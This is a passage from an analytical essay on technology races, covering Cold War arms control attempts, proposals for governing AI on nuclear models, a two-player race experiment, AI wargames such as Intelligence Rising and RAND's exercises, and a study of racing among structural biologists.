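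Cheap countermeasures also allowed the Soviet Union to wait. Its engineers knew roughly how an American shield would have to work, so they could design ways around it before it existed. Governments can test defences against things AI already does, such as finding flaws in software, but not against abilities that no system has yet.

Domestic opposition is easier to observe, at least in democracies, where votes, budgets and opinion polls are public. It may also be less effective than in 1971, when Congress stopped the American supersonic airliner by refusing to fund it. AI companies are spending their own revenue and their investors' money, so opponents would need to pass a law to stop them.

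The disadvantage of being second is the hardest of these conditions to check. In 1971 Congress could see how little the airlines were willing to pay for supersonic aircraft. Observers can now measure how long other developers take to match the best AI model, and a short delay would suggest that coming second matters little. But people who expect AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage think coming second will matter more than it did with earlier models, so past delays cannot show how much it would matter for AGI.

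## Attempts to stop or share a race

The Soviet Union decided for its own reasons not to match the Strategic Defense Initiative. Governments have also tried to restrain races by agreement, or to replace them with joint projects. The five attempts below all involved the United States and the Soviet Union. Two led to treaties, one of which the Soviet Union secretly violated for almost twenty years.

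### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946, while only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the commission's proposal to a report written that March for the State Department by Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants. The consultants doubted that inspectors could police atomic plants run by national governments. They wanted an international authority to own all the uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would spread its plants among several countries so that no country would start far ahead in a new race if the arrangement collapsed. According to OSTI's *international control*, the report left out penalties because they might have suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union.

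Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom President Truman chose largely because Congress would accept him, presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he explained that only the authority could lawfully run dangerous plants, so the discovery of any other plant would be an unmistakable warning of cheating. He also demanded swift punishment and said that no country should be able to escape it by using its Security Council veto. A government that seized one of the authority's plants, he warned, might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

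Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Papers Past's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reports that they would then have until the sixth month to pass laws against violations, and that the veto would remain. According to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko later added that the Security Council could impose sanctions, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. The Dutch delegate replied that thirty countries had signed a 1925 protocol against the use of gas and bacteria in war, but all the major powers had kept researching these weapons and held great stocks of them, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*.

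The main difficulty was the order of the steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium deposits early, while the United States gave up its bombs last. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue. The United States could also have used inspectors' reports to choose targets, at a time when some American generals favoured a preventive war. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs without a reliable way to know whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

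Zaidi and Dafoe argue more generally that monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side may leave the other dangerously exposed. The United States also had something to hide, because it had only about seven atomic bombs in January 1946, when one of its war plans assumed that the air force had 196.

In December the Commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*), by which time the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

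### Whether Stalin would have accepted any plan

Many historians think Stalin would have refused every version. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

Others reply that Stalin never received an offer that would have required the United States to give up anything early on. Zaidi and Dafoe report that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda. Documents from Stalin's archive also show some change in the Soviet position. In October 1946 a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, warned that his side seemed to oppose all verification. On 9 November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. The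 Wilson Center essay treats this as an effort to give the Soviet Union a reasonable-looking alternative while its bomb programme continued.

That is probably right, since the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. But it doesn't make Stalin solely responsible. He might well have signed a treaty under which the Americans disarmed first, and Truman would have refused it. Gromyko added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had more than enough reasons to fail. They think only very different circumstances could have saved it, such as equal military strength or Stalin's death in 1945. They caution, however, that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

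### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

After the Soviet test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to start nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times as powerful. In October the General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists that Oppenheimer chaired, unanimously advised the US Atomic Energy Commission against it. Six of the eight members present thought the United States should never build such a bomb. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop one.

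Fermi and Rabi argued that the pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs could work without inspectors. Instruments would very probably detect a test, and the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. The United States and the Soviet Union were also on more equal terms than in 1946, since neither had a hydrogen bomb.

Truman never put the idea to the Soviet Union. On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that reportedly lasted about seven minutes, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided to go ahead, as military leaders and members of Congress had been pressing him to do. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb design in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955.

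Herbert York, who had directed an American weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb, because a Soviet test would still have left it time to catch up. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness. Soviet physicists were working on the bomb before Truman made his decision. The two men's views are compatible. Stalin would probably have cheated or refused, but if York was right, the United States could have found that out at little risk.

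### Kennedy's offers of a joint Moon flight

In June 1961, less than two weeks after asking Congress to fund a Moon landing, Kennedy suggested to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna that their countries go together. Khrushchev replied that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy repeated the offer publicly at the United Nations on 20 September 1963, and the Soviet government never formally answered. In December, the month after Kennedy's assassination, Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without congressional consent.

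A joint flight would not have needed inspectors, but engineers would have had to show each other their rockets, and the main Soviet space rocket was a modified missile. In 1961 many Americans still believed in a missile gap in the Soviets' favor, and Khrushchev's son Sergei later said that his father refused a joint flight that year because the Americans might have discovered how weak he was.

Sergei Khrushchev also said that his father was ready to accept by late 1963. This claim rests on his memory, but the change would make sense, since American satellites had exposed Soviet weakness by then and the United States was catching up in space. A government has a reason to refuse openness if it is weaker than its rival believes, even when openness would calm the rival.

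### The nuclear test bans, 1958–1963

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests. Voters in the countries that ran the tests knew that fallout landed on them as well as on everyone else.

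In 1958 experts from both blocs agreed that about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect most nuclear explosions above a few kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn, although they had no treaty and none of the stations had been built. American scientists then found that underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought, and that a large cavern could muffle an explosion. The Americans wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded such visits as spying.

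The moratorium lasted almost three years, but work on the weapons continued. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever. It must have prepared for them while it was still observing the moratorium. During the moratorium, Los Alamos also secretly carried out about 35 experiments with tiny nuclear yields.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy and Khrushchev more eager for an agreement on nuclear testing. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year under a complete ban, and Khrushchev offered three. In July 1963 the negotiators avoided this dispute by leaving out underground tests, and they finished the Partial Test Ban in less than two weeks. It prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, all of which each side could detect with its own instruments.

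The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but France and China did not join, and the superpowers moved their tests underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before. American military leaders had made an active underground programme a condition of their support for the treaty.

### The Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

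In November 1969 President Nixon gave up American biological weapons without waiting for a treaty. His advisers thought that they added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries could copy the technology cheaply. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans developing, making or stockpiling biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch had tried to remove.

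Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union enlarged its weapons programme and set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made some vaccines and medicines, which helped to disguise its laboratories' work on plague, smallpox and anthrax. By the late 1980s it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a separate military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

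Nixon had unilaterally ended the American programme, but Ken Alibek, another senior Biopreparat scientist, later said he had believed the Americans were also cheating until he visited their former weapons sites in December 1991. That belief may have helped to sustain the Soviet programme. Ambitious scientists and military officials also wanted the money, and the Soviet government ran little risk of being caught.

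### What agreement depended on

The table counts the moratorium and the treaty that followed it separately.

| Attempt | Relative position | Detection from outside | Visible shared harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Only the US had bombs | Poor | Bombed cities, but no shared harm | No agreement |
| Hydrogen bomb pledge | Neither had one | Good for tests | None | Never offered |
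| Joint Moon flight | Soviet lead in 1961, shrinking by 1963 | Not needed | None | No agreement |
| Test moratorium | Both had hydrogen bombs; US had more warheads | Good, except underground | Fallout | Lasted almost three years |
| Partial Test Ban | As above | Good | Fallout | Treaty, largely kept |
| Biological Weapons Convention | US had already stopped | Poor | None | Treaty, secretly broken |

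The United States and the Soviet Union did not need rough parity to reach an agreement in 1963, when the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. Parity wasn't enough either, as the unused pledge of 1949 shows. An agreement may depend more on whether each side can accept the position it would be left in. In 1963 both could retaliate with hydrogen bombs, whereas a halt in 1946 would have left the Soviet Union with no bomb.

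The ability to detect cheating seems to have mattered more for whether governments kept agreements than for whether they signed them. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention with no means of checking compliance, and one of its main sponsors cheated. They could check compliance with the Partial Test Ban from outside, and they largely kept it. But the two treaties also differed in how much a country could gain by cheating. In 1964, a country could legally test a new warhead underground, so it had little reason to break the test ban.

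Fallout gave governments a reason to limit nuclear testing and shaped the limits they agreed on. Once the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had removed most of the fallout, public pressure for a complete ban faded. Political circumstances also affected leaders' decisions in every case. The Cuban crisis helped Kennedy and Khrushchev reach a deal, while Truman faced pressure to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody can confidently separate these causes, because there are so few cases and they all involve the same two countries.

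### Limits on testing, deployment and development

The Partial Test Ban limited where countries could test. The first strategic arms agreement, signed in 1972, limited how many missile launchers they could deploy, which each side could count by satellite. Neither agreement prevented engineers from designing better weapons. The 1972 treaty on missile defences did forbid the development of some systems, such as those based in space. But American officials told the Senate that "development" began with field tests, partly because neither side could observe laboratory work from outside.

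The Biological Weapons Convention banned development itself, but it failed to restrain the Soviet Union. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also bans countries without nuclear weapons from making them and uses inspectors to check, but it let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs. Agreements between the two leading rivals thus worked best when they covered activities that each could see from a distance. Limits on development were either hard to check or fell mainly on countries that were behind.

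### Nuclear models for AI

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities. It also proposes an agreement that would allow only countries with approved regulation to import advanced chips. Belfield thinks chips could play the role that uranium plays in nuclear controls, because training the largest models requires huge, visible data centres and many steps in making the chips depend on only one to three companies. He accepts that the case would be much weaker if developers found ways to train powerful models with fewer chips or across scattered sites.

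*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls for governments to build the means to halt the most advanced AI work everywhere, and eventually to use them. The test ban is a poor precedent for this because it did not limit development. Inspectors can see a data centre, as they could see Biopreparat's laboratories, but to verify a halt they would also need to know what it was being used for. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) draws on the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s to argue for AI arms control between the United States and China. The test ban that ended that period left both sides free to go on improving their weapons.

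Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one body a monopoly over a dangerous technology. History supports this as a claim about what governments will sign. They rejected the international authority proposed in the Baruch Plan, but founded the IAEA in 1957 and later accepted the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963, Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, though alliances and cost, not just these agreements, held the number down.

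The comparison is imperfect because Baruch made his proposal when only one country had the bomb, while the superpowers backed the later, partial measures when both had it and wanted to keep it from others. Those measures also didn't stop the race between the superpowers. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, their combined arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, two years after governments founded the IAEA, and they kept growing for decades. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA might keep advanced chips from countries that are behind while the United States and China continued to race each other.

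## Experiments and simulation games

Researchers can also study races by paying volunteers to compete in small artificial ones, or by asking officials to act out a hypothetical crisis. Unlike the formal models, these methods show how people behave, but the players are not governments and have little at stake.

### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a company competing with one other for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

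The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20 percent chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be last. This rule gives nine rounds on average, though the instructions wrongly said ten. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each.

In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 points each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. Choosing Unsafe therefore earned a player 1.4 more points that round, or about 3 pence, whatever the rival did.

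At the end of the race, a winner or a tied player, but not a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. In the 60 percent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

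### What one choice was worth

In this example, two players are starting the fifth round of the 60 percent version. They have made the same choice in every round so far, Safe twice and Unsafe twice, so each has 5 steps and 6 points. The table shows how many points a player can expect if the race ends after this round.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 43.3 | 6.6 |
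| Player chooses Unsafe | 69.4 | 37.1 |

If both players choose Safe, they tie with 57 points each. Each has chosen Unsafe in two rounds out of five, so the chance of a setback is 24 percent and the expected result is 57 × 0.76 = 43.3 points. If only one player chooses Unsafe, that player wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, with a 36 percent chance of losing them. The loser keeps 6.6 points.

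With these numbers, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Participants also had to consider two things the table does not show. The race had an 80 percent chance of continuing, and a rival could catch up in the next round.

Over a whole race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. If they always chose Unsafe, they could each expect 61 in the 10 percent version, 27 in the 60 percent version and 7 in the 90 percent version. But against a rival who always chose Safe, a player needed only one Unsafe choice to win. In a nine-round race in the 60 percent version, that choice would be worth about 103 points, with less than a 7 percent chance of a setback.

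### How people played

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished the experiment. The main analysis covers 338 participants and the 2,888 choices they made from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered a prediction that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but participants were no more careful. The researchers added the 10 percent version later, after seeing the results of the other two. Its higher rate of Unsafe choices is narrowly statistically significant. However, the researchers ran the three versions at different times, and the mix of participants differed. About 69 percent of those in the 10 percent version were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent version. The differences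 between versions are no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The results also differ from what game theory predicts. In the simplified version of the game that Fernández Domingos and Han analyse, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe almost all the time at 10 and 60 percent, and always choose Safe at 90 percent. The participants followed neither pattern, and at 90 percent they chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though two players who always chose it could expect to lose nearly everything.

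This matters for models such as RAND's, in which a country switches from racing to caution once the expected harm passes a threshold. If governments responded to danger as weakly as these participants did, convincing them that AGI was more dangerous might not slow them down. But the participants had only a few minutes to learn the rules, and many may not have worked out how much worse their odds were at 90 percent.

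### Copying a rival and falling behind

Neither of the researchers' registered predictions was confirmed, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others from the start, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer quite statistically significant, so part of the apparent copying may be a difference between pairs.

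The paper has weaker evidence for the effect in its title, that falling behind makes people reckless. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant, and only if the analysis includes the player's first choice in the race. But among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again.

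Cause and effect are also hard to separate here. Players fall behind by choosing Safe more often than their rivals, so those who are behind tend to be more cautious people, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. Giving a randomly chosen player a head start would make a cleaner experiment, and could also help resolve the conflict between Armstrong's and Stafford's models about close races.

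Before the race, the researchers asked everyone to choose one of six gambles on a coin toss, to test whether Unsafe choices simply came from people who like risk. The safest gamble gave 28 points whatever happened, and the riskiest gave either 2 or 70. People's choice of gamble did not predict how often they chose Unsafe, and the researchers conclude that the state of the race mattered more than individual attitudes to risk. The result supports this conclusion, but a single gamble is a crude measure of someone's attitude to risk. It is also unclear what a cautious person should do in this game, since choosing Safe lowers the risk of a setback but raises the risk of losing the race.

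The experiment has a more serious limitation as evidence on whether racing makes technology less safe. As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, every participant had a rival. Because nobody played the same game alone, the results can't show whether competition made people take more risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han's review of earlier contest experiments reports that people often take more risks when they are unlikely to win or when the winner takes most of the reward. The effect also varies with a person's gender and with whether they won or lost earlier contests. Few of these experiments resemble a technology race. Daniel Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment does, because players competed over many rounds, but it did not give them a choice between speed and safety.

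### If the harm reached both players

In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and a player who lost the race could not suffer one. An AI catastrophe would probably harm the loser too.

Suppose that any setback wiped out both players' earnings. In the fifth-round example, two players who chose Safe could then expect 33 points each instead of 43, and two who chose Unsafe could expect 24 instead of 37. Sharing the harm would make recklessness worse for the pair, but each player would still do better by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival did.

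That is partly because the loser has so little to lose, which makes the two players almost complete enemies in the terms of Armstrong's model. Suppose the runner-up also received a prize of 60 points, and tied players split the two prizes equally. If a setback still wiped out both players, a player facing an Unsafe rival could expect 43 points from choosing Safe and only 36 from Unsafe. The player would then do better to let the rival win than to add to the danger. A country that came second in a race for AGI would still have its people and economy to protect, so it might have a similar reason to hold back, unless it expected the winner to take those as well.

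Participants may be more careful than these calculations suggest, because someone willing to gamble with their own £2 might be reluctant to gamble with a stranger's. The experiment did not test this.

### Intelligence Rising

In the strategy game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and AI companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Each team wants to develop "radically transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society. Over a series of turns, the teams fund research, adopt policies and bargain with one another, while facilitators work out the consequences. The game began in 2018 as a free-form exercise, and its designers gave it more definite rules the following year.

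In a 2024 paper, the three lead facilitators described what they had learned from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours. An independent party interviewed them in a structured format, asking among other things what decision-makers should know about AI over the next ten years and which storylines, strategies and behaviours had kept recurring.

The facilitators reported that races between the teams made the simulated world less stable. In many games, teams negotiated international agreements, but some did not last. Cybersecurity was often important, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that avoiding a catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation.

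These observations come from three people who know the game extremely well, and the independent questioning added some discipline. But the facilitators did not run the game with and without a race while keeping everything else the same, and they were interpreting games they had run themselves. The 43 games also shared many rules and assumptions, so they are not 43 independent pieces of evidence.

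The game is especially weak evidence about how much safety spending helps. Its designers and facilitators have to decide how much a team's precautions reduce the danger, so a disaster that follows a cut in safety spending partly reflects their assumptions. Players' spending choices are more informative, though players may spend more on safety once they know the game includes a catastrophe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence could lead to war. One reason it gives is that teams that were behind in the game Intelligence Rising regularly went to war. According to the game's facilitators, this happened because a country outside the winner's alliance could see the new AI as a threat to its existence unless a treaty already protected its independence.

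That motive is plausible, but the behaviour may be partly a product of the game. A team that is about to lose has no reason to hold back, because the game will end and its attack won't kill anyone. The Soviet Union did not attack the United States when it was behind on the atomic bomb, but a country behind on superintelligence might have more reason to think its rival's lead would be permanent.

### Exercises with officials and specialists

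RAND has run a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. Girven, a member of the RAND team, said they had played nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year. The two-hour exercises involved policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now says it has run hundreds of simulations.

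Two Moonshots is the scenario closest to a state-led race. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes it after six runs. Participants first receive intelligence reports that China's leaders have decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company claims to have reached AGI already and wants direct government help.

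Participants disagreed about what to do. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

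The same reports of a Chinese sprint led participants to different recommendations, depending on how large they thought the first-mover advantage and the danger were. The exercise therefore did not find that such reports make Americans race regardless of their other beliefs. The advantage and the danger correspond roughly to A − B and c in RAND's two-country game, although Predd and colleagues did not set out to test that model. They also do not say how many participants took each side.

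Participants also wanted better ways to check China's timetable and the company's announcement. But the script included China's decision to start the programme, so they had less reason to ask whether their rival was racing at all.

No team played China in Two Moonshots. The exercise can show that some Americans would seek an agreement, but not whether Chinese leaders would accept or keep one. Intelligence Rising is more useful on that question because its teams have to negotiate with people with different goals, even if those people are only playing Chinese officials.

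Other recent exercises offer less evidence about racing. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* on four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* on ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and starts a pandemic. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* describes a full-day discussion that an institute and the government's Privy Council Office held in Canada in spring 2025. Participants explored possible futures and did not compete.

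The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) has recommended an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. The exercise would cover the opposite danger from the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, since the leading country might be the one that attacks.

### From players to governments

Laboratory experiments let researchers change one thing at a time. They could compare people who have a rival with people who play alone. They could also hide players' progress from each other, which would test Armstrong's prediction that competitors take more care when they know less about each other's progress. Games with officials offer less control, but they can reveal options and misunderstandings that modellers didn't think to include. For example, the participants in Two Moonshots had to decide how to treat a private company that said it had already won.

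The most obvious obstacle to applying these results to governments is that the stakes were so small. The largest prize in the experiment was £2, and participants could earn at most £5 in bonuses over the whole session. People might be far more careful if a mistake could kill millions, or far more frightened of coming second. Raising the prize to £200 might show whether higher stakes make people more or less cautious, but the stakes would still be far lower than in a war.

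The participants' lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it looks. Those in the race experiment were 28 years old on average, and presumably few had any national security experience, while RAND's exercises involve people who do. But experienced American officials still overestimated the number of Soviet missiles many times over, and two hours is very little time for anyone to think through an unfamiliar crisis. The volunteers also had better information than most governments, since their screens showed exactly how far ahead the rival was and how much risk both sides had taken.

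The absence of institutions may be the most important difference between the experiment and a real race. In the experiment, one person chose between Safe and Unsafe within two minutes and bore all the consequences. Government decisions can involve internal bargaining, as they did over Kennedy's missile force. A two-player game has no legislature to satisfy, no departmental budget to protect, and no one who can refuse an order. Researchers could add some of these constraints by giving each side several players with different interests and requiring them to agree on every move.

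## Statistical studies: scientific races, deadlines and arms races

The volunteers in the two-player race experiment had only £2 at stake, and none played without a rival. Studies of real scientists can partly solve both problems. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, compete for credit that affects their careers, but some have much less reason to. Economists can therefore compare rushed and less rushed work on the same kind of task, which they cannot do for atomic bombs or Moon rockets.

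### Racing to solve proteins

To work out a protein's structure, a structural biologist usually grows a crystal of it, fires X-rays through the crystal and adjusts a model of the atoms until it fits the pattern of scattered rays. Spending more time on the crystal or the model tends to make the structure more accurate, but it also gives a competitor more time to publish first.

Hill and Stein (2025) studied this choice in *Race to the Bottom* using data from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 and held nearly 150,000 structures by 2018. Most journals have required researchers to deposit their structures there since the late 1990s. The study's main sample has 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

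Hill and Stein estimated how attractive each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts that researchers already had, such as the protein's type, species, gene and number of earlier papers, to predict how often other scientists would cite the result in its first three years. They call this prediction the protein's "potential". It accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation in the papers' citation ranks, but that is enough to separate proteins that many teams would want from obscure ones.

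They combined three measures of quality into one index:

- how fine a detail the X-ray data reveal
- how well the finished model predicts the tenth or so of the data that the researcher set aside while building it
- how many of the protein's building blocks the model bends at physically unlikely angles

The archive's software calculates or checks all three, so researchers cannot exaggerate the quality of their work. The measures also do not depend on how interesting the protein is.

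The table compares proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. A "race" means that a second team had already deposited a structure of the same protein when the first team's structure became public.

| Outcome | Effect of high potential | Effect after subtracting the pattern in less competitive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a race | Up 3.8 percentage points, from about 6% | – |
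| Time from X-ray data to deposit | About 2.5 months shorter | More than 4 months shorter |
| Quality index | 0.7 standard deviations lower | 0.4 standard deviations lower |

A fall of 0.7 standard deviations would take an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter, and a fall of 0.4 would take it to the bottom third. This can matter in practice because designing a drug to fit a protein requires a fairly precise structure. By one common rule of thumb, about 35 percent of the structures from universities and companies were too coarse for this.

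### Haste or difficulty

Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins have lower-quality structures because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good guide to difficulty, shrank the effect on quality by only about a tenth. They also compared important and unimportant proteins solved under the same lead researcher. A quality gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained, so careless researchers choosing the popular proteins cannot explain most of it.

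Their best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups deposited about a fifth of the structures in the sample. Only 19 percent of their structures led to a journal article, compared with 83 percent of other researchers', so being first to publish mattered much less to them. The quality of their work fell less than half as much as other researchers' as proteins became more important. If the decline were only due to important proteins being harder to solve, it should have been just as steep for both. For unimportant proteins, where there was little competition, the two kinds of researcher did work of similar quality.

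The 0.4 in the table is the difference between the two declines. Hill and Stein consider it a conservative estimate, since the structural-genomics groups may have felt some competition too. But it could be too high if, among the important proteins, those groups chose ones that were easier in ways not reflected in their size.

The groups with less reason to race also finished sooner, taking 0.6 years on average from collecting X-ray data to depositing a structure, compared with 1.7 years for other researchers. This is partly because they usually deposited structures without writing a paper, so it doesn't prove that they worked faster. Still, a programme without rivals isn't necessarily slow, and the formal models' trade-off between speed and care may not hold between organisations that work in different ways.

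Structures that ended up in a recorded race were not measurably worse than the others, which fits the causal story less well. Hill and Stein attribute this to scientists responding to the rivals they expect, whereas the archive shows only the rivals who turned up. They therefore compared human proteins, which more teams compete for, with those of other species. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and their structures were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. Taken literally, these figures imply that going from no chance of a race to certainty lowers quality by seven standard deviations. An effect that large suggests either that recorded races are a very poor measure of competition or that human proteins differ in some other way.

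Hill and Stein avoided some of these difficulties by running an experiment. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and randomly told them that the chance of a rival team was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment, and scored 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, scientists in most other fields gave similar answers. The random assignment makes this good evidence about cause, but the answers describe intentions, and only about a tenth of the biologists invited completed the survey. The biologists also planned to cut their precautions far less than their schedules, which is a milder response than the models of a technology race assume.

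### The cost of repairing rushed work

Later work by other scientists eventually made up most of the lost quality. Replacing each first structure with the best later version, Hill and Stein found, closed about three quarters of the gap. But the first improvement came after 3.1 years on average, and a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat nearly all the work.

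Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. For the low figure, they assume $80,000 per structure and count only the repeats that fully made up the lost quality, about 19,000. For the high figure, they assume $160,000 and count all of the nearly 55,000 repeats, whether or not they improved anything. The high figure is hard to accept as the cost of racing, because scientists may have had other reasons to solve a protein again. Hill and Stein don't subtract the benefit of having the first structure sooner from either figure.

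Structural biologists once informally limited such races. If a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let it finish without competing. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer. Some journals now promise to consider papers by teams that narrowly lost a race, which reduces the advantage of being first. SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a policy brief from a Stanford research institute, recommends more government funding for collaborative projects like the structural-genomics groups. Governments helped to create these less hurried groups, although the groups were not trying to beat another country.

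### What scientists think they will lose

Scientists race because they expect to lose something by coming second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured that loss in 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017. In each race, the losing team had deposited its structure before the winner's became public, so it had finished most of its work without knowing that it would lose. The losing paper received 21 percent fewer citations and was nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. It still earned about 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations, so the races were far from the winner-take-all contest in many economic models.

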